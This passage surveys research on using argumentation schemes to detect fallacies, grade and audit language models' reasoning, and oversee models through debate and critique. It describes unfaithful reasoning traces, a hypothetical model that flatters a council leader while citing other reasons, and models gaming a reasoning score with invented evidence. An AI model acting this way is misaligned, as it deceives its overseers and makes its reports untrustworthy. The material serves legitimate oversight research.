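A detector could also raise many false alarms because it reacts to the style of machine-written text or associates a topic with a particular fallacy. The wrong-scheme arguments test for this. In the example, a detector that reacted to style or topic would call both new arguments appeals to authority about equally often. A detector that followed the scheme would call the engineer argument an appeal to authority and the lorry argument a slippery slope.

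ModernBERT's labels followed the argument's scheme. It gave wrong-scheme arguments the fallacy label matching their own scheme in 85.9% of cases, and the original fallacy's label in only three of 738 (0.4%). Averaged over the eight types, it applied the original fallacy's label to scheme-matched arguments 40.9 percentage points more often than to wrong-scheme ones. The difference was much smaller for appeal to nature and false dilemma than for most other types.

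The paper states that the two sets of arguments differ only in their schemes, but its prompts show other differences. Scheme-matched arguments had to keep the original conclusion, while wrong-scheme arguments only had to keep the topic. Gemini also had to check that a reader would recognise the new scheme in a wrong-scheme argument, which may have made the scheme unusually obvious. DeepSeek never checked whether these arguments answered their critical questions, and people later confirmed only 77.5% of a sample as valid. All this may have inflated the 85.9% figure, but the finding that the label follows the scheme doesn't depend on that exact figure.

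*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* concludes that the classifier has learned which scheme an argument uses, but not whether the argument uses it correctly. This conclusion is probably too strong. The control shows that when the classifier wrongly flags a sound argument, it names the fallacy that matches the argument's scheme. But a classifier with some ability to tell sound arguments from fallacious ones would show the same pattern in its mistakes, for example by calling a sound appeal to an expert an "appeal to authority". Comparing how often the classifier flags sound arguments with how often it flags real fallacies would show whether it has any of this ability.

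The paper's other figures imply that ModernBERT flags roughly 85% of real fallacies. About 40% of the CoCoLoFa comments are valid, and the model labels 81% of all comments correctly, with a false-positive rate of 16.6%. When it mislabels a fallacy, it chooses "none" 77% of the time. It flags 58.9% of the fallacies' sound counterparts, and this lower rate suggests some ability to tell the two apart, though the difference could also come from the way Gemini writes.

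The researchers also looked for scheme-matched arguments written by people. They picked 25 candidates by hand. The annotators confirmed ten of these, and the researchers added the three from the earlier sample. ModernBERT flagged seven of these 13 arguments (54%), compared with 21 of 110 arguments that used none of the eight schemes (19%). This agrees with the main result, but the 95% confidence interval for the 54% figure runs from 29% to 77%.

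### Three language models

ModernBERT might have learned its behavior from the benchmark it was trained on, so the researchers repeated the test with three general-purpose language models. Each model labeled every argument with one of the eight fallacies or "none". In a second test, it only classified each argument as fallacious or not. The "separation" in the table is how much more often a model applied the original fallacy's label to scheme-matched arguments than to wrong-scheme ones. The last column is the flag rate for scheme-matched arguments minus the rate for the benchmark's own valid comments.

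| Model | Benchmark's valid comments flagged | Scheme-matched arguments flagged | Separation (points) | Gap when asked only yes or no (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on CoCoLoFa | 16.6% | 58.9% | 40.9 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | 45.6 | −33.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | 31.0 | −7.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | 25.5 | −25.6 |

When the models had to name a fallacy, both Claude models flagged a larger share of the scheme-matched arguments than of the ordinary comments, while Qwen flagged about the same share of each. When they only had to answer yes or no, all three flagged a smaller share of the scheme-matched arguments than of the ordinary comments. The yes-or-no result is the one to hope for, since Gemini wrote the scheme-matched arguments to be sound and many of the ordinary comments are poorly argued.

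The paper's explanation is that an ordinary comment often fits none of the eight names, so a model that has to choose from the list answers "none" even if it would rate the reasoning as poor. The yes-or-no question removes this restriction. That makes sense, but it also means that the list of names is partly responsible for the high rate of false alarms on sound arguments. GPT-4 showed the same pattern on the fourteen hand-built arguments, where asking only "fallacy or not" reduced its false alarms from five to two. A designer should probably ask first whether an argument is fallacious, and ask for the type of fallacy only if the answer is yes.

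The paper presents the separation as the more stable result because it appears in all three models. But it exists only when a model has to name a fallacy, so it can't show whether the models confuse recognition with judgment when they give a plain verdict.

The experiment is also limited because the researchers turned off the models' thinking mode and told them to give only the label, so the models could not reason before answering. A person who had to judge the Hawking argument in one word might also respond to its general shape. Critical questions are meant to prevent such snap judgments, but the experiment didn't test a model that works through the questions first.

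The results don't support the paper's further claim that the effect "attenuates with capability", meaning that it is weaker in more capable models. Sonnet 5 showed less separation than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same family, but Qwen3.6-27B showed the least, even though the paper calls Sonnet 5 the most capable detector tested. Three models from two families are also too few to establish a trend.

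The separation depends partly on how readily a model flags arguments in general. A model that flags 38% of the scheme-matched arguments can't have a separation much above 38 points. Dividing each model's separation by its flag rate for these arguments gives about 68% for Haiku, 77% for Qwen and 82% for Sonnet. By this rough measure, Sonnet raises fewer false alarms than Haiku, but they follow the scheme at least as closely.

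### A benchmark with sound look-alikes

Touché, a series of competitions on argument analysis, built its 2026 fallacy task around such hard cases. *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) reports that the organisers chose each of the task's non-fallacious Reddit comments because its reasoning resembled a particular fallacy. A sound appeal to authority, for example, would test whether a system flags all such appeals. The organisers did not write matched pairs, so the sound and fallacious comments can differ in topic and style.

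In the official results from Touché (2026), the best system using ordinary text had a macro F1 of 0.807. It identified 78% of the fallacies and recognised 83% of the sound arguments as sound. The organisers' language model baseline recognised only 23% of the sound arguments and was no better than guessing overall.

The results offer some independent support for the idea that naming a known fallacy's type is easier than judging whether an argument is fallacious. The team that did best at naming scored 0.859 with eight types to choose from, but only 0.751 at detecting fallacies. The winner of the detection task did worse at naming (0.638), though 27 of its naming answers were missing or invalid and counted as wrong.

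Teams could also use versions of the comments that the organisers had rewritten with knowledge of the correct labels. In an example about unreliable Hondas, the rewritten comment adds that two bad cars are "all the proof anyone needs". Scores rose to 0.957 on these texts. A simple program that counts words reached about 0.88, so the rewriting evidently made the labels largely predictable from the words alone. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a system can judge an argument whose wording doesn't signal its flaw.

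Scheme Foils tested its CoCoLoFa-trained detector on Touché's sound arguments, and the detector flagged 26.2% of them as fallacious. This is between its rates for ordinary valid Reddit comments (16.3%) and for the paper's own scheme-matched arguments (42.9%). Choosing sound arguments that resemble a fallacy therefore produces a harder test than the older benchmarks, but an easier one than writing a sound counterpart for each fallacy. The detector labelled only 15% of the flagged Touché arguments with the fallacy they were supposed to resemble, so the scheme explains fewer of its mistakes here.

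### Training on matched pairs

If detectors flag sound arguments because their training data contains few that look like fallacies, adding more of them should help. Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tried this with 703 pairs of arguments, each with a fallacious argument and a valid one that differed from it as little as possible. Training on CoCoLoFa plus these pairs reduced a small model's false-positive rate from 64% to 26.7% on a set of 300 Reddit examples. The model's score on CoCoLoFa, the standard benchmark, rose by only 0.4%, so testing on that benchmark alone would have missed most of the benefit.

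In Singh's tests of Llama models, the results also depended heavily on the prompt. With optimised prompts the models reached F1 scores of 90–94%, but with simple prompts like those an ordinary user might write, they flagged 54–74% of valid arguments as fallacious. An auditor who relies on a model judge should therefore set the prompt in advance and test it on sound arguments as well as fallacies.

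### Fallacies without a scheme

Walton's account doesn't cover every fallacy. *A Dataset of News Comments with Common Logical Fallacies* cites more than a hundred types. Scheme Foils could match only five of the eight types in CoCoLoFa directly to one of Walton's schemes. False dilemma, appeal to nature and appeal to worse problems fitted less well.

Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026), in *Beyond Logical Forms*, argue that the schemes cover too few fallacies to be used directly for classifying them. They had models derive patterns from examples instead. Llama 3.3 70B first explained why each argument in a training set committed the fallacy on its label. OpenAI's o4-mini then looked for what the arguments and explanations had in common, replacing their subject matter with placeholders. This usually produced three to six patterns per class, such as:

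- P is true because nobody has disproved it.
- A lacks trait X, which is supposedly typical of group G, so A doesn't belong to G.
- The speaker responds to the original issue by turning to an irrelevant topic.

They tested the patterns on LOGIC, a collection of short examples from educational websites with 13 classes of fallacy. Adding the patterns to the prompt raised the accuracy of all six models, by 8.5 points on average. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, rose from 62.7% to 73.2%. The patterns also beat a set of hand-written templates, partly based on Walton's schemes, by an average of 10.7 points.

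This is good evidence that the patterns help models name fallacies, but not that they help models tell sound arguments from fallacious ones, because every argument in LOGIC is fallacious. A detector that used the patterns on ordinary text might have the same trouble with sound arguments that resemble fallacies. The first pattern above is close to Walton's argument from ignorance, which can be reasonable after a thorough search. If engineers have inspected every part of the bridge and found no cracks, that is a good reason to think there are none. Walton's questions for this scheme include whether the search went far enough, but the extracted pattern has no such test.

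The third pattern, the red herring, is harder to fit into Walton's account. Changing the subject is not a bad use of an otherwise good pattern of argument, so it has no obvious matching scheme and no list of critical questions. A checker could cover such cases with a general question: are the premises relevant to the conclusion? Relevance is one of Godden and Walton's three standards.

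## Can schemes be used to grade or audit a model's reasoning?

Grading with critical questions can give fairly consistent scores for how well a model defends a position. Studies so far have not shown that a good score means the position is right, or that the reasons the model gives are the ones that led to it.

### Grading student essays

Researchers tried scheme-based grading on students before they tried it on models. *Applying Argumentation Schemes for Essay Scoring* (Song, Heilman and colleagues, 2014) examines 600 essays from a graduate admissions test that asks students to criticise a short argument. In a sample question, the president of a car company argues that the company should drop its oldest models and build sporty cars because the number of new drivers is growing. A good essay might point out that new drivers don't necessarily want sporty cars.

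Four annotators marked each passage that raised a critical question. Song and colleagues then added these annotations to e-rater, a program that predicts essay scores from features such as grammar, word choice and organisation. On 40 test essays for each essay prompt, the correlation between predicted and human scores rose from 0.852 to 0.866 for one prompt and from 0.761 to 0.821 for the other.

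These gains came from a single measure, the share of sentences that raised any critical question, so good essays evidently raise more relevant objections. Breaking that share down by type of question, and thus by scheme, did not improve the prediction (0.866 and 0.817).

Automating the annotation was harder. A program that looked for sentences raising critical questions agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.438, compared with about 0.6 between the annotators. When Song and colleagues trained the program on essays about one test question and tested it on essays about the other, kappa fell below 0.3. Each test question also needed its own list of objections. *Toward the Automated Scoring of Written Arguments* describes such lists for 20 test questions.

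Essay graders also have the advantage of knowing an argument's schemes before any student starts writing, because the test's writers supply the argument. A model chooses its own argument, so anyone grading its answer has to identify the scheme first.

### Nine models and 200 moral dilemmas

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, put critical questions to the models themselves. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas that have no clearly preferred answer, and graded how well each model defended its decision. The procedure has four phases:

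1. **Answer.** The model decides what to do, in its own words. The researchers keep both the reasoning that came before the decision and the justification that the model presents to the reader.
2. **Scheme and questions.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 picks the most prominent scheme in each text from a list of thirteen. If none fits, it can choose from about 45 others. It then rewords the scheme's critical questions to suit the dilemma.
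3. **Defence.** The model answers the questions, once for its reasoning and once for its justification.
4. **Scoring.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score each defence separately.

The scoring follows the philosopher Trudy Govier, whose three criteria for a good argument closely match Godden and Walton's standards:

- **Acceptability:** it is reasonable to believe the premises. "Dr Lee has never made a mistake" would fail.
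- **Relevance:** the premises bear on the conclusion. "The bridge is a much-loved landmark" is no reason to think it safe.
- **Grounds:** the premises together give enough reason for the conclusion. "Dr Lee inspected the north pier" may be true and relevant, but it leaves out the rest of the bridge.

Irrelevant premises can't provide adequate grounds, but relevant ones can still be too weak. Grounds are therefore the hardest criterion to meet.

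The judges mark each answer as "not met", "partially met" or "fully met" on each criterion. They also mark the defence as a whole for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency (here, whether it deals adequately with the critical questions). A single "not met" anywhere counts as a failure. The average score counts "not met" as 0, "partially met" as 0.5 and "fully met" as 1.

| Model | Average score | Defences that failed | Judges disagreed on failure | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
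|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | 0.5% | not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 4.3% | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 2.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 1.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 29.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 3.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large | 0.74 | 12.8% | 4.5% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 30.3% | 58.0% |

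Overall, 18.2% of the scored defences failed, and Claude and Llama accounted for about two thirds of the failures. The judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and human reviewers settled the other 352. GPT-5.4's results cover only its justifications, because OpenAI encrypts the reasoning it returns. For Claude and Gemini, the "reasoning" is a summary from the provider.

### Why did Claude fail so often?

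Almost no defence failed on relevance, and few failed on acceptability. Claude's failures were mostly on overall sufficiency, where 51.1% of its defences failed. Llama's were mostly on the grounds for individual answers (46.9%).

Claude looks much worse by failure rate than by average score. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the same average, 0.79, but failed only 4.3% of the time. Much of the difference comes from whether the judges chose "not met" or "partially met". Gemini averaged just over 0.5 on overall sufficiency, so the judges must have given it "partially met" nearly every time. Claude averaged 0.31 on overall sufficiency for its reasoning and 0.21 for its justifications. But it scored about 0.95 on the acceptability of its individual claims, well above Gemini's 0.72 to 0.77.

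Defences with the lowest scores for grounds were nearly as long as those with the highest, with medians of 738 and 767 words. But the weak defences contained more hedging. Words such as "may" and "perhaps" made up about 1.3% of the text in defences with low scores for grounds and 0.9% in the others. Phrases such as "I think" or "unclear" appeared in 34% of the defences with low overall sufficiency and 18% of the rest. Only 2.1% of scored defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument outright.

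Henselmans and colleagues conclude that models tend to qualify their positions when questioned, rather than reverse them. They see this mostly as evasion, and cite Walton and Erik Krabbe's point that dialogue becomes pointless if an arguer backs away from every commitment that gets difficult.

But some of the hedging may have been justified, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous dilemmas. Suppose a model advises closing the bridge until engineers have checked it, and is then given a critical question about side effects. The model replies that the closure might delay ambulances, and that if the delay is serious, ambulances should cross one at a time. This policy is better than the original, but a judge could mark the reply down because it no longer fully supports closing the bridge.

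Claude's scores fit this explanation. A qualified claim is easier to believe than a bold one, but gives less support to a firm conclusion, so a cautious model should do well on acceptability and badly on sufficiency. An evasive model could show the same pattern. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric records when a model narrows its claim, but not whether it was right to do so. They propose tests in which the people affected by a decision can accept or reject a concession.

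The word counts don't show that hedging caused the low scores either. Song and colleagues' program also learned to associate "perhaps" and "may" with sentences that raised no critical question, so hedging may accompany vague thinking. A researcher could test this by removing only the hedges from some defences and having the judges score both versions. If the versions without hedges scored higher, the rubric would be rewarding a confident tone.

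### How reliable are the judges?

Much of the 89.6% agreement could be due to chance, because most defences passed. Two judges who each failed 18% of defences at random would agree about 70% of the time, so the figure corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.65. For Claude and Llama, where about half the defences failed, the judges disagreed on nearly a third of the cases, which gives a kappa of only about 0.4. Some of the trouble with Llama arose because it often didn't follow the required answer format, so the program treated its whole response as reasoning.

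Claude chose every scheme in the study, helped score the defences and was one of the models under test. There is no sign that it favoured itself, since it had the highest failure rate and GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences on overall sufficiency about as often as Claude did. GPT-5.4 was also both a judge and a model under test, and it did best, but Claude's verdicts on GPT-5.4's defences were almost identical to GPT-5.4's own.

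A more serious concern is that both judges could make the same mistakes, which would have gone unnoticed because the human reviewers settled only the cases where the judges disagreed. Human experts also find sufficiency hard to judge. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen et al., 2024) analysed three experts' ratings of about 300 arguments. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.27 on whether the premises were sufficient and 0.17 on whether an argument dealt with enough counterarguments. Claude's and Llama's failures were concentrated on criteria very similar to these.

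Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rate the arguments several times. Its ratings agreed with each other much more than the experts' ratings did, with an alpha of about 0.7 on both criteria. But on the arguments where all three experts agreed, its sufficiency ratings systematically differed from theirs. Newer models may be better judges, but the moral dilemma study did not compare its judges' scores with independent experts' scores.

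### Did the models really change their arguments?

The reasoning and the justification used the same scheme on only 58% to 80% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Henselmans and colleagues call this "rhetorical recoding", meaning that a model explaining its decision to a reader switches to a scheme that is easier to defend in a short text. Value-based practical reasoning, which argues from a goal and the values behind it, fell from about 72% of reasoning texts to 67% of justifications, while argument from consequences rose from about 8% to 16%.

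Labelling errors could explain part of the mismatch. On average, the labels differed on about 28% of dilemmas. Henselmans and colleagues do not report having Claude label the same text twice, so the consistency of its labels is unknown. If Claude gave the same text a different label 15% of the time, roughly half of the mismatch could be noise.

A comparison with human labellers suggests this is a real possibility. Because one scheme was very common, randomly paired labels would have matched about half the time, so the average match of 72% gives a kappa of about 0.45. That is within the range for pairs of people labelling the same arguments, who reached 0.39 for *Question Time* and 0.723 for the Clinton–Trump debate.

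The shift towards consequences went mostly in one direction, so random errors would not easily explain it. But the models may not have changed which considerations they treated as most important. "Tell the patient the truth, because honesty will protect her trust in her doctors" appeals to both a value and a consequence, and Claude had to choose one label. For most models, the reasoning was 1.5 to 5 times as long as the justification. If the justification left out the value and kept the consequence, the label would change even though the argument had only been shortened.

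The models also defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications, by about 0.02 to 0.04 points on most criteria, which Henselmans and colleagues had not expected. When defending its reasoning, a model had access to both the reasoning and the justification, but when defending its justification, it usually had access only to the justification. The extra material may account for some of the difference. The researchers point out that giving the model equivalent help with both defences would show whether it does.

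### TRACE: an audit record with a score

Henselmans and colleagues question a model after it has made a decision. *TRACE*, published in July 2026, proposes building the check into an AI agent's operation, so that the agent has to write a record before it saves something to memory or carries out a plan. The record states the claim, the type of reasoning, the scheme, the evidence and any unresolved objections, and ends with a verdict such as "accept", "reject" or "defer". *TRACE* compares it to a flight recorder, which makes it possible to investigate a crash.

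One of its proposed measures, SchemeFit, combines two quantities:

SchemeFit = SchemeF1 × (answered critical questions / applicable critical questions)

SchemeF1 measures how accurately a system identifies schemes in arguments that people have already labelled. Suppose a system has a SchemeF1 of 0.80, and its record contains answers to four of the six questions about Dr Lee. Its SchemeFit is 0.80 × 4/6, or about 0.53. If it answers the other two questions, its SchemeFit rises to 0.80, even if the answers are poor.

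The paper's main example is an argument that schools should pay for music lessons to improve maths results, because pupils who take them do better in maths tests. The argument moves from a correlation to a cause, then from the supposed effect to a policy. The record's questions for the first step are whether something else could explain both the lessons and the scores, whether good maths students are more likely to take up music, and whether the link would hold in an experiment. For the second step, there is one question about alternatives, such as maths tutoring, and one about side effects. The original argument contains no answer to any of these five questions, so its SchemeFit is zero.

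But *TRACE* also counts a critical question as answered when a formal test covers it, and records any failure in a separate measure. The formal test for causal claims covers the first three of the five questions. Once that test has been run, a system with perfect scheme identification would score 0.6, even though the causal claim would still lack adequate evidence. SchemeFit therefore measures how much of the questioning is complete, and readers have to look elsewhere in the record for the result.

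The verdict in this example is more informative than the score. It provisionally accepts that music students do better, defers judgment on whether lessons cause the improvement, and rejects the policy as stated. It also names evidence that could settle the causal claim, such as a study that assigns music lessons at random.

*TRACE* offers no experimental evidence that such records improve decisions. Besides the music example, it describes a flood rescue in which an agent holds back a boat because a prediction of success is unreliable, but the figures are invented. It does specify in advance what would count against the design. One planned test compares two identical agents over several weeks, with only one required to write a record before saving a memory. If that agent doesn't make fewer mistakes than the other, *TRACE* would consider the record useful only as an archive.

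### How fluent answers could game the grade

Asked whether Dr Lee is trustworthy, a model could write that she "has a long record of integrity and no known conflicts of interest" without looking anything up. SchemeFit would count the question as answered. A model trained to raise its SchemeFit score could learn to write such sentences for every item on the list, making its records less reliable even though they would look more thorough.

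*TRACE* anticipates some of this, warning that a system optimising for the paper's combined score could pad a record with worthless alternatives. It proposes strict limits, for example on unsupported premises, that good scores elsewhere could not offset. Such a limit would catch the invented sentence about Dr Lee if an auditor checked its source. But the limits apply to what the record contains, and *TRACE* concedes that a system could invent evidence that passes all of them.

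Scoring the quality of the answers, as Henselmans and colleagues do, makes gaming harder because an irrelevant or self-contradictory answer should lose marks. They also say that their method catches defences that rest on false premises, but the study provides little evidence for this. The dilemmas are invented, so there are few outside facts to check, and acceptability failures were rare. A judge with no access to the inspection records could easily accept the sentence about Dr Lee's integrity.

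If judges do mark down justified hedging, a model could improve its grade by sounding more certain. Training on that grade might then produce a model that stops admitting doubt. A fair rubric would have to reward answers such as "I don't know whether Dr Lee inspected the bridge, so my recommendation depends on finding out."

*TRACE* suggests a better test than counting answers, in which an auditor removes the supposedly decisive evidence and runs the evaluation again. If the verdict stays the same without the inspection report, it probably did not depend on the report, even though the report was recorded as decisive. The auditor can also reword passages that contain no evidence, which should leave the verdict unchanged. A system could still pass with a forged report, so somebody also has to check the sources.

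### Defensible, true or faithful?

A grade for reasoning could be measuring any of three things, each of which needs a different test.

| What the grade is about | In the bridge example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A defensible text | The model answers the critical questions about Dr Lee well | Score the answers |
| A true conclusion | The bridge is safe | Inspect the bridge and run a load test |
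| A faithful account | Dr Lee's opinion led the model to recommend reopening | Change her opinion in the prompt and see whether the recommendation changes |

Suppose the council leader asks a model for advice and clearly wants the bridge open. The model recommends reopening to please her, then cites Dr Lee's inspection and answers every question about it. The text is defensible and the bridge may well be safe, but the account is not faithful, because it leaves out the model's reason for recommending reopening. An auditor would want to know this, because the model might give the next council leader the same advice about a dangerous bridge.

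*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one that reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer, and treats the validity of the reasoning as a separate question. Critical questions test the written argument, so they can't reveal an influence that the text leaves out.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which researchers added a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. Models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. A grader using schemes would see whatever other argument the model wrote and ask the critical questions for that argument. The grader would not ask the questions about expert opinion, even though the expert's opinion is what influenced the model.

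Du and colleagues tested whether a reader can tell which steps in a trace mattered. They cut off a model's solution to a maths problem after each step and had the model finish it 50 times. A step's importance is the change in how often the model reaches its original answer:

importance = P(same answer, with the step) − P(same answer, before the step)

In one geometry solution, the model checked for an error twice, and the two checks looked equally important in the text. The first made no difference, but during the second the model found a sign error in the position of a point, and its chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

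The better model judges beat a simple baseline at picking out the important steps, but they fell well short of the best score the measurements allowed. Training a judge for the task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong and much less when it was right. The experiments used small Qwen3 models with up to eight billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the strongest systems. The measure also makes a necessary step look unimportant if the model would take it in nearly every attempt, because writing it down then hardly changes the odds.

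Other studies find that a trace can be misleading about when a model reaches its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared what nine open-weight models wrote with signs of an answer forming in their internal activity. The two often did not match, most commonly because a model had already reached its answer and kept writing apparent reasoning. Someone applying critical questions to those later steps would be examining an argument that played no part in producing the answer.

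Ordinary training does little to prevent this. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) explains that developers reward reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero for correct answers in the right format. This reward encourages traces that help the model get the answer right, whether or not they validly derive it.

Traces can still be useful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, though the study tested only one kind of hint. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that the contents of a trace influence the final answer, but that models don't report this influence. So an auditor can't determine whether a model relied on its stated reasons by asking it.

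Comparing a model's reasoning with its justification, as Henselmans and colleagues do, can't settle the question either. If pleasing the council leader was the real reason for the model's answer, both texts might still cite Dr Lee and leave out the leader. They would then count as a match because they use the same scheme.

An auditor could still use critical questions to decide what to change in an experiment. To test whether a model relied on Dr Lee's expertise, the auditor could rewrite the prompt to make her an accountant, or to have her firm earn a bonus from the reopening, and see whether the recommendation changes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* treats sensitivity to such targeted changes as evidence that a trace is connected to the decision. If the recommendation didn't change, the auditor would have to rule out other good reasons for it, such as a successful load test mentioned in the same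 prompt.

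## What do experiments on AI debate and critique show?

When a model answers critical questions about its own argument, nobody argues the other side. Researchers who study AI debate add an opponent, often a second copy of the same model, and measure whether a weaker judge reaches the right answer more often. The judge's accuracy usually improves if the opponent has information the judge lacks or is better at spotting errors. Otherwise it improves little or not at all.

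### Two models and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for training AI systems on questions that people can't easily check:

1. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
4. One agent's win is the other's loss, so it pays to expose the opponent's mistakes.

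In their example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess this last claim, without comparing all the beaches and forecasts. In Dung's terms, the debate follows one chain of attacks through a graph that may be far too large to show anyone.

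The debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Critical questions depend on a similar assumption, that a flaw is easier to recognise once somebody points it out. A resident who would never have thought of Dr Lee's bonus can see at once why it matters. But Walton's lists supply the likely objections to a type of argument, while a debater has to find the best objection to the particular argument being made.

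Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time can settle problems in the class NP by checking one answer and its supporting evidence. If two perfect players debate in front of the same judge, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that is thought to be much larger and includes perfect play in many board games. Real debaters and judges make mistakes, so Irving and colleagues treat the claim about lying as a matter for experiment. In their small test, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents with opposing answers chose the pixels.

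### Debates about a hidden text

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with language models. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story without seeing the story. The debaters could read and quote from it.

The experimenters compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, defends an answer and responds to the judge's questions. They gave the consultant the correct answer to defend half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

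| What the judge had | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Consultancy resembles critical questioning without an opponent, although the judges made up their own questions. Consultancy helped human judges a good deal but model judges only slightly. Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing one. This raised the judge's accuracy in debate but lowered it in consultancy, where no opponent could rebut a persuasive case for the wrong answer.

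Much of debate's advantage could have come from the quotations. A resident who can't get the inspection report would learn a lot from hearing two engineers quote it in a debate, but an auditor who already has the report needs a different kind of help.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including maths, logic and science questions. Some tasks hid an article from the judge, while others let the judge see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it did much less well against letting the judge answer alone. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, debate made GPT-3.5 a little more accurate as a judge, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate. On tasks with a hidden article, giving the judge the article worked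 better than debate.

In a variant closer to real use, the consultant defended whichever answer the model itself preferred. The judge was about as likely to believe the consultant when that answer was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the consultant, the judge caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. Protocols in which a model defends its own decision, such as that of Henselmans and colleagues, may therefore make wrong decisions hard to detect.

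### One critique is often enough

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a simpler arrangement. A strong model solves a programming or logic problem. A critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, accepts or rejects the solution and gives reasons. A weaker model then reads the problem, the solution and the criticism, and judges whether the solution is correct.

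An updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds maths problems. The table gives the judge's macro F1 for each pair of models.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | With one critique | With critique and rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
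| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

A single critique raised the score by 7 to 19 points in four of the eight rows and made little difference in the others. Rebuttals added almost nothing. Elasky and colleagues count five successes because they mainly compare debate with consultancy, in which the solver also argues for its solution and no one argues against it. In the gpt-oss maths row, consultancy lowered the judge's score from 0.750 to 0.682. Debate brought the score back up, but no higher than when the judge saw only the solution.

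On the code and logic tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The gpt-oss judge did not meet the second condition. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had checked the solution itself in 67–82% without a critic but in only 16–31% with one.

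Even a judge that benefits from a critic may rely on it too much. On the programming problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, which explains some of this drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was often "rubber stamping" the critic's conclusion.

A commenter objected that this method is "a scaffolded grader" and not debate, because the critic is free to agree. The objection matters when testing whether competition makes models honest, but it matters less for an audit, since a checker that uses critical questions would also be a scaffolded grader.

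### Critiques for human readers

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) had already found that written critiques help people find faults in summaries. Participants looked for faults in summaries of long passages. Another person had written some of the summaries to be subtly misleading. Half the time, participants also saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

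| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of their criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The people who planted the flaws decided which criticisms were valid. Help from the model barely raised the share of invalid criticisms, although participants had already discarded any suggestions they found unconvincing. Even with help, participants missed more than half of the planted flaws.

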